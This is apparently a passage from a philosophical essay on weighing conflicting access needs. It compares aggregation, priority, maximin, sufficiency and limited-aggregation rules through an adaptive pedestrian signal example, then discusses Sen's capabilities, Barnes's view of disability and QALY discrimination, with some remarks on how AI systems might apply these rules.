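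This distinction is useful in the couple's case. The spouse may be sensible to make the best of television without subtitles, but their contentment may still be weak evidence about who should give way. Likewise, an AI system could offer captions to a user who has never complained without assuming that the user is confused about what is good for them.

### Unchangeability

Gorman imagines one person who becomes overstimulated in loud places and another who prefers a loud pizzeria to the quiet one across the street. The second person could probably be more flexible with a little effort. On this approach, a claim is a need to the extent that the person did not choose it and could not change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt similarly thinks that a need based on a desire has special moral force only if the person can't get rid of the desire.

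To rank two needs, one would ask which person could adapt more easily. The spouse could turn off a noisy fan or try therapy, but most of what helps involves changing the surroundings. Gorman might learn to ignore the captions. If so, the captions should be on, even though Gorman wants them off more strongly than the spouse wants them on.

Some neurodivergent traits are easy to change, though. Taking Adderall, a medicine for ADHD, may be easier than losing a lifelong dislike of subtitles, but it would be strange to conclude that the dislike, rather than the ADHD, is the need. Other traits are hard to change and deserve no accommodation. Someone might be ashamed of a prejudice against certain colleagues and unable to lose it, but that would not entitle them to meetings without those colleagues.

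Many people are also proud of being neurodivergent and would not change if they could. Gorman objects that they shouldn't have to disown part of themselves to get access. Gorman credits Cohen with the idea that disowning a preference matters, but Cohen attributes it to Dworkin and argues against giving it independent weight. In Cohen's view, disowning a taste matters only as a sign that the person did not choose it.

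Cohen also distinguishes having a taste from bearing its cost. Lovers of Alban Berg's music may be glad to love it and still regret that concerts are expensive. Cohen thinks it might be right to provide a concert hall for them even if they refuse free lessons in liking something cheaper. In the same way, an autistic employee can be proud of being autistic and still object to being shut out of meetings. The objection from pride is therefore weaker against Cohen's version than against a test that requires people to disown their traits. (Cohen later softened his position on choice as well. As Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, describes, he gave up the view that chosen disadvantages never deserve compensation, because of tastes that rest on a judgment about what is valuable.)

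A more serious problem is that tests based on choice treat people differently according to how they became disabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised theories like Cohen's for this. An employee who lost their hearing by ignoring warnings about loud music needs captions just as much as one who was born deaf. Knowing who is at fault for a need does not help to decide whether it is one. When two needs conflict, it seems reasonable to ask who can adapt more easily now, provided that the answer includes the burden of adapting.

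### Membership of an oppressed minority

People's feelings about their own needs are unreliable if oppression has shaped them, so Gorman also considers a test based on the oppression itself: an access claim is a need if meeting it helps to repair the wrongs done to an oppressed group. A 1950s housewife who saw nothing to complain about was still entitled to liberation, and her claim had a weight that her husband's dislike of cooking did not. This test explains why someone who has stopped asking still has a claim, which is hard to explain if needs are identified by strength of preference or felt suffering.

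Two needs would then rank by how much discrimination people with each trait have faced, or by how much of a person's life it affects. This would probably favour the spouse, since autistic people have faced a great deal of discrimination and Gorman had never heard of ventral simultanagnosia. But most comparisons would be much less clear, and Gorman worries about an "Oppression Olympics" in which people compete to be the most wronged. The comparison may even be impossible, because work on intersectionality, which studies how forms of oppression combine, suggests that a person's disadvantages can't be divided into units and added up.

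Gorman's most telling counterexample is a child born with a neurological condition that nobody has seen before. If needs depended on past discrimination, this child would seem to have only preferences until enough mistreatment had built up, because nobody has yet discriminated against people with the condition. One could reply that the child belongs to the wider group of neurodivergent people, who have faced oppression, but we would still face the original question of why this condition puts the child in that group when an unusual taste in music would not.

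Disability labels can't be used to decide between two people who both have one, as Gorman and the spouse now do. They may be enough for simpler decisions, such as who gets an adjustable desk. Adi Goldiner, whom Gorman cites, argues that identifying with a disability label is enough to justify workplace accommodations, because the stigma outweighs anything a person might gain by pretending.

### Needs that people recognise at once

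The blog post *All access needs are equal, but some access needs are more equal* complains that people accept captions, braille and sign language without much debate but treat a request for a written agenda as a preference. The writer likes oat milk in coffee but will drink soy, and calls that a preference. Without a clear agenda, however, the writer needs a great deal of extra mental effort to take part in a meeting.

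People may dismiss requests that resemble something they would enjoy themselves. Everyone gets tired, so a seat for someone with chronic fatigue sounds like a luxury. Everyone would like a break, so when a neurodivergent employee asks for five minutes to process a discussion, colleagues suggest that the employee step out while the meeting continues. No reasonable person would dismiss a wheelchair user's request for step-free access on the grounds that everyone finds stairs tiring.

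The post also blames the discredited theory that each person is a visual, auditory or hands-on learner for leading institutions to treat formats as matters of taste. Its evidence is personal experience, so it doesn't show how common any of this is. The explanation is plausible, though, and it should worry anyone who plans to give an AI system a list of approved accommodations, because the list would probably include captions and leave out agendas.

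The proposed remedy is to take people at their word. That is a good rule when meeting a request is little trouble for others, and it guards against testimonial injustice. But it can't settle the subtitles case, where both people are telling the truth.

### What a system could observe

An AI system can observe users' requests, settings and behaviour, and each of the four criteria shows up differently in them. Strength of preference seems the easiest to detect, because users repeat requests, undo changes and complain. But these actions show how much users insist, and access fatigue makes them insist less. Ratings that record only which answer a person chose reveal even less about how much they cared.

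Gorman suggests using willingness to take part as a sign of both strong preference and suffering. A video service, for example, could notice that someone stops watching whenever subtitles appear. Stopping is reasonably good evidence that something is wrong, but carrying on is poor evidence that nothing is. Gorman's spouse carries on, and employees sit through compulsory meetings however hard they find them. People who expected to be shut out may never have joined, so the system has no record of them.

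A system could also look for signs of struggle, such as rewinding, long pauses or repeated mistakes, but it would miss harms that appear later, like the pain Cohen's man feels after he moves his arms. Asking people directly how they feel could become intrusive. Cohen jokes about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether the householder is unusually happy today, and few users would want an assistant that kept asking such questions.

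To find out how changeable a need is, a system could offer an alternative and see whether the user accepts it. If the deaf participant is happy with still text, the moving text could be replaced. But acceptance wouldn't show how much effort the alternative takes, and the system shouldn't test people by removing features they rely on. To find out whether a user belongs to a minority, the system would have to ask for a diagnosis or guess one. Given how models responded to disclosures of autism and screen-reader use, many users would have good reason not to answer.

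It would often be better to ask what goes wrong without the setting, because the answer can reveal a need even when the person has no diagnosis. But this depends on people understanding their own difficulties. Before the diagnosis, Gorman could have said only that subtitles were distracting, and someone who mildly disliked them would say the same. A more specific question, such as whether Gorman could still follow the pictures with the subtitles on, might have revealed the difference.

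## Adding up, giving priority and protecting the worst off

An AI system that has correctly identified someone's access need still has to decide how much other people should give up to meet it. Philosophers have proposed several rules for weighing one person's large loss against many people's small ones. A traffic light is a good example for comparing these rules because everyone's losses are measured in seconds.

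### A traffic light that can wait

Most pedestrian signals stay green for a fixed time, which is too short for some people. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) describes a signal that adjusts. It uses heat-sensing cameras and an image-recognition model to detect people with wheelchairs, walking frames, crutches, white canes or luggage. If one of them is on the crossing, the controller extends the green.

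Ni and colleagues set the length of the extension by measuring how much longer these pedestrians take than the general population. An extra 5.8 seconds is enough for 95% of people with walking impairments. The controller works in whole seconds, so their maximum extension is 6 seconds. Blind and partially sighted pedestrians get up to 8 seconds, and people with luggage, pushchairs or dogs get up to 3. The extension ends soon after the cameras stop detecting the person, so the average for someone with a walking impairment was only 2.9 seconds.

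When people from several groups cross together, the controller puts blind pedestrians first, then people with walking impairments, then people with luggage. This ranking leaves nobody on the crossing short of time, because the highest-ranked group also gets the longest extension. The extension delays people waiting in traffic, but Ni and colleagues did not measure by how much.

In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) simulated 10,000 crossings, each by one pedestrian. They compared an ordinary signal with one that adds three seconds, at most twice, if it detects a vulnerable pedestrian with less than four seconds left. The ordinary signal left 9.10% of pedestrians stranded in the road when time ran out, and the adaptive one left 2.60%. The simulation assumed good light and no jaywalking. They also based the ordinary signal's length on each pedestrian's assigned walking speed.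 A real fixed signal gives everyone the same time, so it might strand more slow walkers than the simulated one.

The adaptive signal extended the green once in 10.6% of cycles and twice in 1.5%. Over 10,000 crossings, that adds 4,080 seconds of red for traffic and leaves 650 fewer pedestrians stranded, or about 6.3 seconds of red for each stranding prevented. Aly and ElAarag conclude that the disruption is slight, but they did not simulate the traffic. They cite an earlier study of an adaptive signal in which pedestrians' travel times improved by 30% and vehicle delays rose by 11%.

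In a single decision with invented numbers, a man with a walking frame reaches the kerb a few seconds after the light has turned green. He can cross now if the signal adds 6 seconds; otherwise he has to wait 90 seconds for the next green. Extending the green would make 30 people in cars and buses each wait 6 seconds longer, or 180 person-seconds in total. This isn't strictly an access conflict, since they will still get where they are going, but either he or they must wait longer. For this example, the man is assumed to be worse off than any of them, although that can be hard to judge in practice.

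### Adding up every second

The utilitarian sum is the rule of choosing the option that produces the most total welfare. If every second of waiting is equally bad, the drivers' 180 seconds outweigh the man's 90, and the light should change on schedule. Under this rule, extending the light is better only if fewer than 15 people would have to wait. With 1,000 people, the drivers would lose 6,000 seconds, and the case for extending looks hopeless.

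The rule treats everyone's welfare as equally important, which is a large part of its appeal. But seconds are only a rough measure of welfare. If standing is painful for the man, a second at the kerb may be more than twice as bad for him as a second in a car is for a driver. The sum would then favour extending even with 30 people waiting, while still giving his welfare the same weight as everyone else's.

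A forum dispute about reserved parking shows why a total must include every time each person is affected. The post *Not every accommodation is a curb cut effect* weighs 20 seconds of extra walking against five minutes of limping. One commenter objected that this compares a single trip with a single trip. The proper calculation, the commenter argued, multiplies the five minutes by the number of times disabled drivers use the space, and the 20 seconds by the number of times other drivers park further away. The commenter thought that such accommodations could very easily lower total welfare.

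By the post's figures, a reserved space lowers the total if it inconveniences more than 15 other drivers for each disabled driver who uses it. If a second of limping is three times as bad as a second of ordinary walking, the limit rises to 45. The commenter had also been injured several times and could never get a permit in time, so some people who would benefit from the spaces can't use them. The post's author agreed that beyond some point, adding spaces does more harm than good. US law requires roughly 2% to 4% of spaces to be reserved, with more at hospitals.

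The commenter is right about the arithmetic, but neither side counted any drivers, so the dispute shows only that the answer varies from one car park to another. The objection is weaker against the traffic light, which delays traffic only when the cameras detect someone, whereas an empty reserved space makes other people walk further all day. The post makes a similar point about bus seats that anyone may use until a wheelchair user boards.

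A more basic objection is that when utilitarians add up gains and losses, enough trivial losses can outweigh any serious one. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, recalls that in 1990 officials in Oregon used cost-effectiveness to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They recommended tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

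Utilitarians can reply that outrage is a poor guide here. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) notes that the philosophers John Broome and Michael Huemer argue that intuitions against adding up small losses are unreliable. It is hard to imagine what a million headaches amount to. But people who reject the Oregon ranking usually understand that many teeth were at stake, and they don't think the number matters.

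### Extra weight for the worse off

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In its usual form, the rule is to choose the option with the largest value of

$$\sum_i f(w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s welfare and $f$ is a function that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. A gain to someone badly off therefore adds more to the total than an equal gain to someone well off.

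Suppose each of the man's seconds at the traffic light counts $k$ times as much as a driver's, and $n$ people are waiting. The light should extend if $90k > 6n$. With 30 people waiting, his seconds would have to count more than twice as much as a driver's. With 1,000, they would have to count about 67 times as much. Because $k$ depends on how badly off he is and not on how many people are waiting, a large enough crowd will always outweigh him.

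One simple way to choose the weights is to square each person's wait before adding. If the drivers would otherwise not have to wait at all, the man's 90 seconds become 8,100, and each driver's 6 seconds become 36. The light would then extend for him unless more than 225 people had to wait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes an example from Derek Parfit that supports the priority view. Blue faces 100 days of pain, and a number of other people face 10 days each. A doctor can treat either Blue or all the others. On a utilitarian view, the doctor should treat the others if there are more than ten. Parfit thinks most of us would treat Blue, and that the real reason is that Blue would otherwise be so much worse off.

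The weight looks arbitrary. An engineer who counts the man's seconds one and a half times would let the light change on schedule, one who counts them three times would extend it, and it isn't clear how either could show that the other is wrong. Defenders of the priority view can fairly answer that utilitarians also use a weight, because they give everyone a weight of one, and that this needs a defence too. Still, someone programming the light has to pick a number, and the priority view doesn't specify which.

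The priority view also has the Oregon problem. Voorhoeve points out that on standard versions of the view, enough mild headaches still outweigh a death, although it takes more of them than it would on the utilitarian sum. A defender would have to accept this and say that numbers do matter. That is easier to accept at the traffic light than in a hospital, since even the man with the frame might agree that 1,000 people shouldn't have to wait for him.

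In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) see a similar disagreement in AI research. They describe alignment work as mainly utilitarian and AI ethics work as prioritarian or egalitarian.

### Looking only at the worst off

Maximin is the rule of picking the option under which the worst-off person or group does best. The man waits 90 seconds if the light changes on schedule, but nobody waits more than 6 seconds if it extends. Under maximin, the light should therefore extend, whether 30 people are waiting or 1,000. In the larger case, drivers and passengers would lose a total of 100 minutes to save him 90 seconds.

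Maximin also has awkward implications when people are nearly equally badly off. Suppose the signal could either shorten one disabled pedestrian's wait from 90 seconds to 89, or let 50 others cross immediately instead of after 85 seconds. Under maximin, the signal should save the disabled pedestrian one second, which even someone who cares about disabled pedestrians has no reason to want.

John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, meant it for the basic institutions of a society and did not think it suited small-scale decisions. Limiting the rule this way answers the objection, but also makes it useless for controlling a traffic light, and probably for most of what an AI assistant does in a day.

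A better reply might be to apply maximin to the policy for all of a city's traffic lights instead of to each green light. In Aly and ElAarag's simulation, extensions added about 0.4 seconds to the average cycle. Even someone who drove through twenty such junctions a day would lose only about 8 seconds, so the policy wouldn't come close to making drivers the worst-off group. But it could still be a bad policy if many people each lost a little, because those losses would make no difference under maximin.

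Neither of the two adaptive signals follows maximin strictly, because both limit how long they wait. Ni and colleagues designed their extensions to cover 95% of each group, which leaves out the slowest 5%. Those people are probably worse off than the other 95%, so under maximin their needs would come first.

### Making sure everyone has enough

Sufficiency is the view that making sure each person has enough matters most, so benefits to people below some threshold take priority over benefits to people above it. If 60 seconds is the longest anyone should have to wait to cross a road, the man falls below the threshold and the drivers do not, so the light should extend for him whether 30 or 1,000 people are waiting. If the threshold is 120 seconds, everyone already has enough, and the choice depends on another rule. If that rule is the utilitarian sum, the light should change on schedule.

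This view fits access needs quite well, because being able to take part is a kind of threshold. It also explains why the blind participant's claim to spoken updates seems different in kind from a colleague's wish for a more pleasant voice.

Too much depends on where the threshold is set. If it is 60 seconds, someone who would wait 61 seconds takes priority over any number of people who would wait 59, although their situations are almost the same. If the aim is to get as many people as possible over the threshold, designers also have a reason to help those just below it and give up on those far below. The 95% standard has this drawback, because designers could meet it at every crossing in the country and do nothing for people who need 20 extra seconds.

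Defenders can reply that the threshold need not be arbitrary. The philosopher Roger Crisp sets it by asking whether someone is badly off enough to warrant compassion. Few people would feel much compassion for a man who has to wait 90 seconds, but most would if he were stuck in the road as traffic started to move. Defenders can also give more weight to people further below the line, which removes the incentive to help only those nearest to it. Both replies make sufficiency more plausible, but the second makes it more like the priority view.

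### Adding up only comparable losses

T. M. Scanlon, who argued that the need for a decent diet is more urgent than the wish to build a monument, also rejects adding up different people's losses. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if no principle allowing it could be justified to everyone affected. Each person may object to a principle because of what it does to them, but people may not combine their objections.

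In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped under a transmitter during the World Cup final and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for a huge audience. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses nearly as much as he does. By the same reasoning, the traffic light should extend for the man, because no driver would lose more than 6 seconds, while he would otherwise lose 90.

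The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results overall, would also rescue the technician. So the example is weaker evidence against adding up losses than it first appears.

A complete ban on pooling also causes problems. In another of Parfit's cases, Blue and a large number of other people each face 100 days of pain. A doctor can spare Blue all 100 days, or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Blue would gain more from the first option than anyone would from the second, so the ban seems to require treating only Blue. Parfit calls that conclusion clearly false. Blue is no worse off than the others, so the priority view gives no reason to favour Blue, and under maximin the doctor should help everyone.

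The ban also makes it hard to explain why a lifeguard should save five drowning swimmers rather than one, since each swimmer has the same objection to being left behind. One contractualist answer is that the lone swimmer's claim cancels out only one of the five, leaving four that nothing outweighs. This answer works only when the claims are equal. Parfit imagines a choice between one person suffering agony for 100 years and a million people suffering it for 100 years less a day. The one person's complaint is slightly stronger, so the claims don't cancel.

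Limited aggregation, the view that small claims may be added up only against claims of comparable size, avoids these results. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) presents a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. The rule is to ignore irrelevant claims, add up the strengths of the relevant ones, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

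Voorhoeve thinks preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are. In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% agreed with him on both points. Another 31.2% would save the life either way, and only 4.1% thought enough cases of either paraplegia or headache could outweigh it. But the respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

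To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks us to imagine having the weaker claim. We are to care about ourselves as much as morality permits, and about a stranger as little as it permits. If we would then put our own claim first, it is relevant. Someone could permissibly use their only dose of a medicine to avoid paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache.

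This test applies less clearly to the traffic light. Most people would think it rude not to hold a lift for 6 seconds for someone with a walking frame if the next one was 90 seconds away. If the drivers owe the man the same courtesy, their claims are irrelevant, and the light should extend even with 1,000 people waiting. But one could also think both delays are so minor that a driver may put their own first. The drivers' claims would then all count, and 30 of them would probably be enough to outweigh his. A small difference of opinion about manners therefore decides whether 1,000 people's claims count fully or not at all. Mann mentions Alec Walen's proposal to soften this by making a claim's weight decline gradually as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens.

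Daniel Hausman objects that limited aggregation seems to forbid treating minor ailments while anyone is dying, yet public health systems treat them without much protest. A city that followed the view could never retime its lights to save drivers a few seconds while a crossing remained dangerous. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious. He adds that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that treats minor ailments too, in which case the treatment takes nothing from people who are dying. In Oregon, treatment for minor ailments did compete with lifesaving treatment for the same money, and he thinks the public's reaction supports his view.

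The most difficult objection involves three options. Mann imagines a choice between saving one person's life, saving 100 people from serious injury, and saving a million people from headaches. Suppose serious injuries are relevant to a death, and headaches are relevant to serious injuries but not to a death. Suppose also that 100 injuries outweigh one death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one injury. Then preventing the injuries is better than saving the life, preventing the headaches is better than preventing the injuries, and saving the life is better than preventing the headaches. A controller that compared these options two at a time would never settle on one.

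Voorhoeve answers by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The headaches then don't count because someone's life is at stake, and we should prevent the injuries. Critics find this odd because, if the life could not be saved, we should prevent the headaches instead. A rescuer would therefore have to find out whether someone can be saved, even though the rescuer will not save that person either way.

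Voorhoeve thinks ordinary morality works similarly. Someone with a spare room may choose to live alone instead of housing an asylum seeker. If a friend they have promised the room to then asks to stay, it would be wrong to refuse just to keep their privacy, but they may give the room to the asylum seeker instead. The friend's request means they may no longer choose to live alone, even if the friend doesn't get the room.

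The analogy is good, but Mann argues that Voorhoeve's rule still gives the wrong answer in other cases. She proposes that satisfying a claim can be a reason to choose an option over one particular alternative without being a reason to choose it overall. A reward model can't represent reasons of that kind, because it gives each option a single score.

Groups with both strong and weak claims raise a further problem. Patrick Tomlin argues that limited aggregation gives inconsistent results when one side is mixed in this way, and Mann defends it against him in *The relevance view*. On the reading she favours, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. If one of the vehicles at the light were an ambulance carrying a patient, the patient's delay would count against the man's wait, but the other drivers' 6 seconds still wouldn't.

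### When the walker is already in the road

Suppose the man has started to cross and is still in the road when his time runs out. He now risks being hit by a car, rather than losing 90 seconds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without an extension he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, and that he would otherwise live another 40 years. On average, he would lose about 12,600 seconds of life, or three and a half hours.

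| Rule | 30 people delayed, he waits | 1,000 people delayed, he waits | 1,000 people delayed, he is stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Do not extend | Do not extend | Extend |
| Priority view | Extend if his seconds count more than double | Extend if his seconds count about 67 times as much | Extend |
| Maximin | Extend | Extend | Extend |
| Sufficiency | Extend if 90 seconds is too long to wait | Extend if 90 seconds is too long to wait | Extend |
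| Limited aggregation | Extend if 6 seconds is too little to count against 90 | Extend if 6 seconds is too little to count against 90 | Extend |

By the utilitarian sum, extending is now better unless more than about 2,100 people would have to wait, even if a second in traffic is as bad as losing a second of life. Few junctions ever have that many people waiting. In the simulation, preventing each stranding took about 6.3 seconds of red, or about 190 person-seconds if 30 people were waiting. A utilitarian should want the adaptive signal too, unless the real risk to a stranded walker is far smaller than 1 in 100,000. The rules differ much more on the man at the kerb, where less is at stake.

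Risk creates a different problem for rules that compare people one at a time. If we treat the man's claim as a claim not to be killed, no driver's delay could count against it. But the same reasoning would seem to ban driving altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him while he is walking his dog. His loss is greater than the inconvenience a ban on driving would cause anyone else, so he seems to have the strongest objection to allowing driving.

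One way out is to reduce each claim in proportion to its probability. Driving then becomes acceptable, because each person takes a small risk in return for large benefits. The stranded man still comes first, because his average loss of three and a half hours is far more than each driver's 6 seconds. But if his chance of being killed were one in a billion, his average loss would be little more than one second, which is less than any single driver's, and the light should change on schedule. A government that timed every light in a country this way could expect one death for every billion people it left stranded, and the person killed would lose 40 years so that each driver could save 6 seconds.

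## Who counts as worse off, and what a benefit to them is worth

The traffic-light example depended on the assumption that the man with the walking frame was worse off than the drivers. Applying maximin or the priority view requires judging who is worse off, and disability makes that hard to judge. The man might be happier than most of the drivers. He might also say that walking slowly isn't a misfortune, and that his only problem is a green light timed for faster people.

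### Turning resources into welfare

Suppose an AI system divides 100 minutes of human staff time between two customers whom a company's chatbot couldn't help. One is sighted and the other is blind. The same amount of time does the blind customer half as much good because the company's forms work badly with her screen reader. For both customers, each extra minute helps less than the one before. For illustration, let $m$ minutes give the sighted customer $\sqrt{m}$ units of welfare and the blind customer $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$.

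| What the system does | Minutes (sighted, blind) | Welfare (sighted, blind) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total welfare | 80, 20 | 8.9, 2.2 |
| Gives equal minutes | 50, 50 | 7.1, 3.5 |
| Does the best for whoever has least welfare | 20, 80 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The largest total comes from giving the blind customer a fifth of the time. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used a similar case against utilitarianism. He compared a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from the same income. A utilitarian dividing money between them would give the pleasure-wizard more, so the disabled person would receive fewer pounds as well as getting less out of each one.

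Sen doesn't claim this always happens. If an extra minute helped the blind customer more than the sighted one, a utilitarian would give it to her. But he objects that utilitarians look only at how much good the next minute would do and ignore how badly off she already is.

Giving each customer 50 minutes of staff time may seem the obvious compromise, but it ignores the trouble one of them has with the forms. It resembles Rawls's approach, which measures how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities. Measured by staff time, the two customers would be equally well off. Sen calls this way of measuring a kind of fetishism, because it treats goods as valuable in themselves when what matters is what they do for people.

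The last row of the table favours the blind customer, but only while her welfare is lower. Sen imagines a disabled person whose jolly disposition makes him as happy as anyone else. Like Cohen's Tiny Tim, he still seems to have a claim to help, and neither low welfare nor a shortage of goods explains that claim.

Sen explains that the man lacks a "basic capability", the ability to do something basic such as move about, meet his nutritional needs or take part in the social life of his community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, capabilities are the valuable things a person has real access to being or doing. By this measure, the blind customer is worse off if she can't submit the form, even if she is cheerful about it.

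Measuring capabilities suits access needs well, since these also concern what people are able to take part in. But someone has to decide how much each capability counts, and Sen accepts that the answer will depend partly on the society. Changing the measure also doesn't settle which rule to use, because, as Sen notes, one could add up capabilities just as utilitarians add up welfare. A system that maximised the number of completed forms would again send its staff to sighted customers, whose forms take less time.

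### Is disability itself a disadvantage?

The blind customer's difficulty in this example comes from badly made forms. In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a similar view of disability in general. On this "mere-difference" view, a disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. On the rival "bad-difference" view, the disability itself makes them worse off.

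*Mere Difference* (MacDougall 2025), a set of teaching slides on Barnes's article, states the main objection: if disability isn't bad, then causing it is permissible, but causing it is not permissible, so disability is bad. A related objection is that, on Barnes's view, it would be wrong to prevent or cure disability.

Barnes rejects the first step. According to *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong*, she gives two other reasons not to disable people. One is that adjusting to a disability is hard. Someone who goes blind at forty has to learn new ways to read, work and get about, even if life as a blind person is no worse afterwards. The other is a principle against interfering in other people's lives. The paper agrees with her conclusion but argues that these reasons fail in a number of cases. Newborn babies are probably a difficult case for her view, since they have no habits to change.

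The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also argued that Barnes could not explain why causing disability is wrong. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they misdescribe her view and overlook special problems about what people can know when they discuss disability. One such problem is presumably that many people with firm opinions about life with a disability have never been disabled.

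A different criticism is more useful for deciding who should get priority. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of the bad-difference view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Barnes criticizes the stronger claim that disability makes people worse off automatically or by its nature. She could accept the weaker claim and blame the difference on how societies treat disabled people.

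Disabled people can claim priority even if Barnes is right that disability does not by itself make a person worse off. A rule that favours the worse off depends on how badly off someone is now, so it still applies to a person whom society has made worse off. Barnes (2009) also argues that disabled people are a legitimate minority group, which suggests a comparison with other groups whose disadvantages come from how people treat them.

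Barnes's view does affect when the blind customer has a claim to extra staff time. The customer is worse off when she needs the company's forms, but perhaps not when she asks the chatbot about opening hours. A system that treated every blind user as badly off in every conversation would make the mistake Barnes objects to. If the company repaired the forms, this particular claim would disappear.

Some claims to priority don't depend on a barrier of this kind. A user in constant pain may have a claim even if society treats them perfectly. In an interview for Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, Barnes accepted a summary of her position in which only some disabilities are mere differences and constant pain is a bad difference.

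### Putting a number on a benefit

Health economists have argued for decades about how disability should affect the value of a benefit. Many measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. Beckstead and Ord say in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that blindness commonly gets a weight of 0.5, so 20 years as a blind person would count the same as 10 years in full health. A health service that maximises QALYs funds the treatments that produce the most QALYs for its money.

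John, Millum and Wasserman (2016), in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, work through some examples with a weight of 0.55 for paraplegia, which they use without endorsing it. Yin will be paraplegic without surgery, and Sam will have an unstable ankle, which has a weight of 0.80. Each will live another 40 years, and surgery would restore either of them to full health:

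$$\text{Yin: } 40 \times (1 - 0.55) = 18 \qquad \text{Sam: } 40 \times (1 - 0.80) = 8$$

Yin should go first, as most people would expect. But suppose Valentina and Deepak will both die without a liver transplant, and there is only one liver. Either would live 20 years with it. Valentina is otherwise healthy, and Deepak is already paraplegic:

$$\text{Valentina: } 20 \times 1 = 20 \qquad \text{Deepak: } 20 \times 0.55 = 11$$

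The liver should therefore go to Valentina, because Deepak is disabled.

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, uses the term "double jeopardy" for cases where a misfortune lowers the quality of someone's life and the health service then uses that lower quality as a reason not to save them. Harris doesn't object to using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient. A person may well prefer a shorter, healthier life, but it doesn't follow that a healthier stranger should live instead of them.

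Any AI system that maximises expected benefit can do the same thing, even if it doesn't use QALYs. The system that shared out staff time gave the blind customer less help because the company's forms had already put her at a disadvantage. It needed only a record that staff time did less good when spent on customers like her, and no information about her blindness.

The philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues replied to Harris in 1995. According to Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, they first pointed out that maximising QALYs often helps disabled people. People in poor health usually have more to gain from a treatment that improves quality of life, as Yin did.

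For lifesaving treatment, they asked what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know which patient they would be. Pomona College suggests that the argument works best as a calculation of expected benefit. Someone with an equal chance of being Valentina or Deepak can expect 10 QALYs if the liver always goes to the healthier patient, because they have a 50% chance of getting 20, but only 7.75 if a coin toss decides. Chappell, in *Against “Saving Lives”*, defends the related view that preferring the larger benefit, whoever receives it, is a way of showing equal concern for everyone.

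Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in staying alive, whatever their health. He also objected that self-interested people who didn't know their own position might agree to something unjust, such as slavery, so their agreement would not make a rule fair.

John and colleagues point out that Singer's argument looks weaker when one considers whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40 and would live to 80 if saved. One has a constant quality of life of 1.0 from birth, and the other 0.55. If doctors save the healthy patient, someone who doesn't know which patient they will be has an equal chance of a life worth 80 QALYs or one worth 22. If doctors save the disabled patient, the two lives are worth 40 and 44. The first policy has the higher average, 51 against 42, but a cautious person could reasonably choose the second to avoid the risk of a life worth only 22.

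A simple correction would be to count every year of life as 1, whatever the person's health. Valentina and Deepak would then have equal claims, but curing Yin's paraplegia would be worth nothing, because her years would already count in full. John and colleagues call this the "QALY trap", and to avoid it they propose a moderate version of the priority view. With the numbers above, Deepak's QALYs would have to count about 1.8 times as much as Valentina's for their claims to be equal.

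This solution depends on Deepak being worse off than Valentina. If Barnes is right, Deepak may not be worse off, or may be worse off only because of how other people treat him. The weight of 0.55 would then be the mistake, and Deepak would need an accurate weight more than priority.

Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that QALY weights reflect the preferences of the general public and not those of patients. Some conditions score below zero, so extending the life of someone who has one counts as a loss, although patients usually consider their lives well worth living. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* describes the usual defence that the public pays for healthcare and so should decide what different states of health are worth. Paying for healthcare may be a reason to let the public set the budget, but it doesn't make people without a condition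 good judges of what it is like. Sighted raters who train an AI model would have the same limitation if they had to judge how much a feature helps a blind user.

Better weights would not remove every difficulty. In Beckstead and Ord's main example, a clinic can treat only one of two patients. It can give Alice 45 years of life, but she will be blind. It can give Beth either 60 years blind or 35 years in full health, and Beth prefers the 35 healthy years.

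- Choosing Alice's 45 blind years over Beth's 60 would favour a smaller benefit for no apparent reason.
- Giving Beth the 60 years would pointlessly override her own preference.
- Choosing Beth's 35 years over Alice's 45 would discriminate against Alice for being blind.

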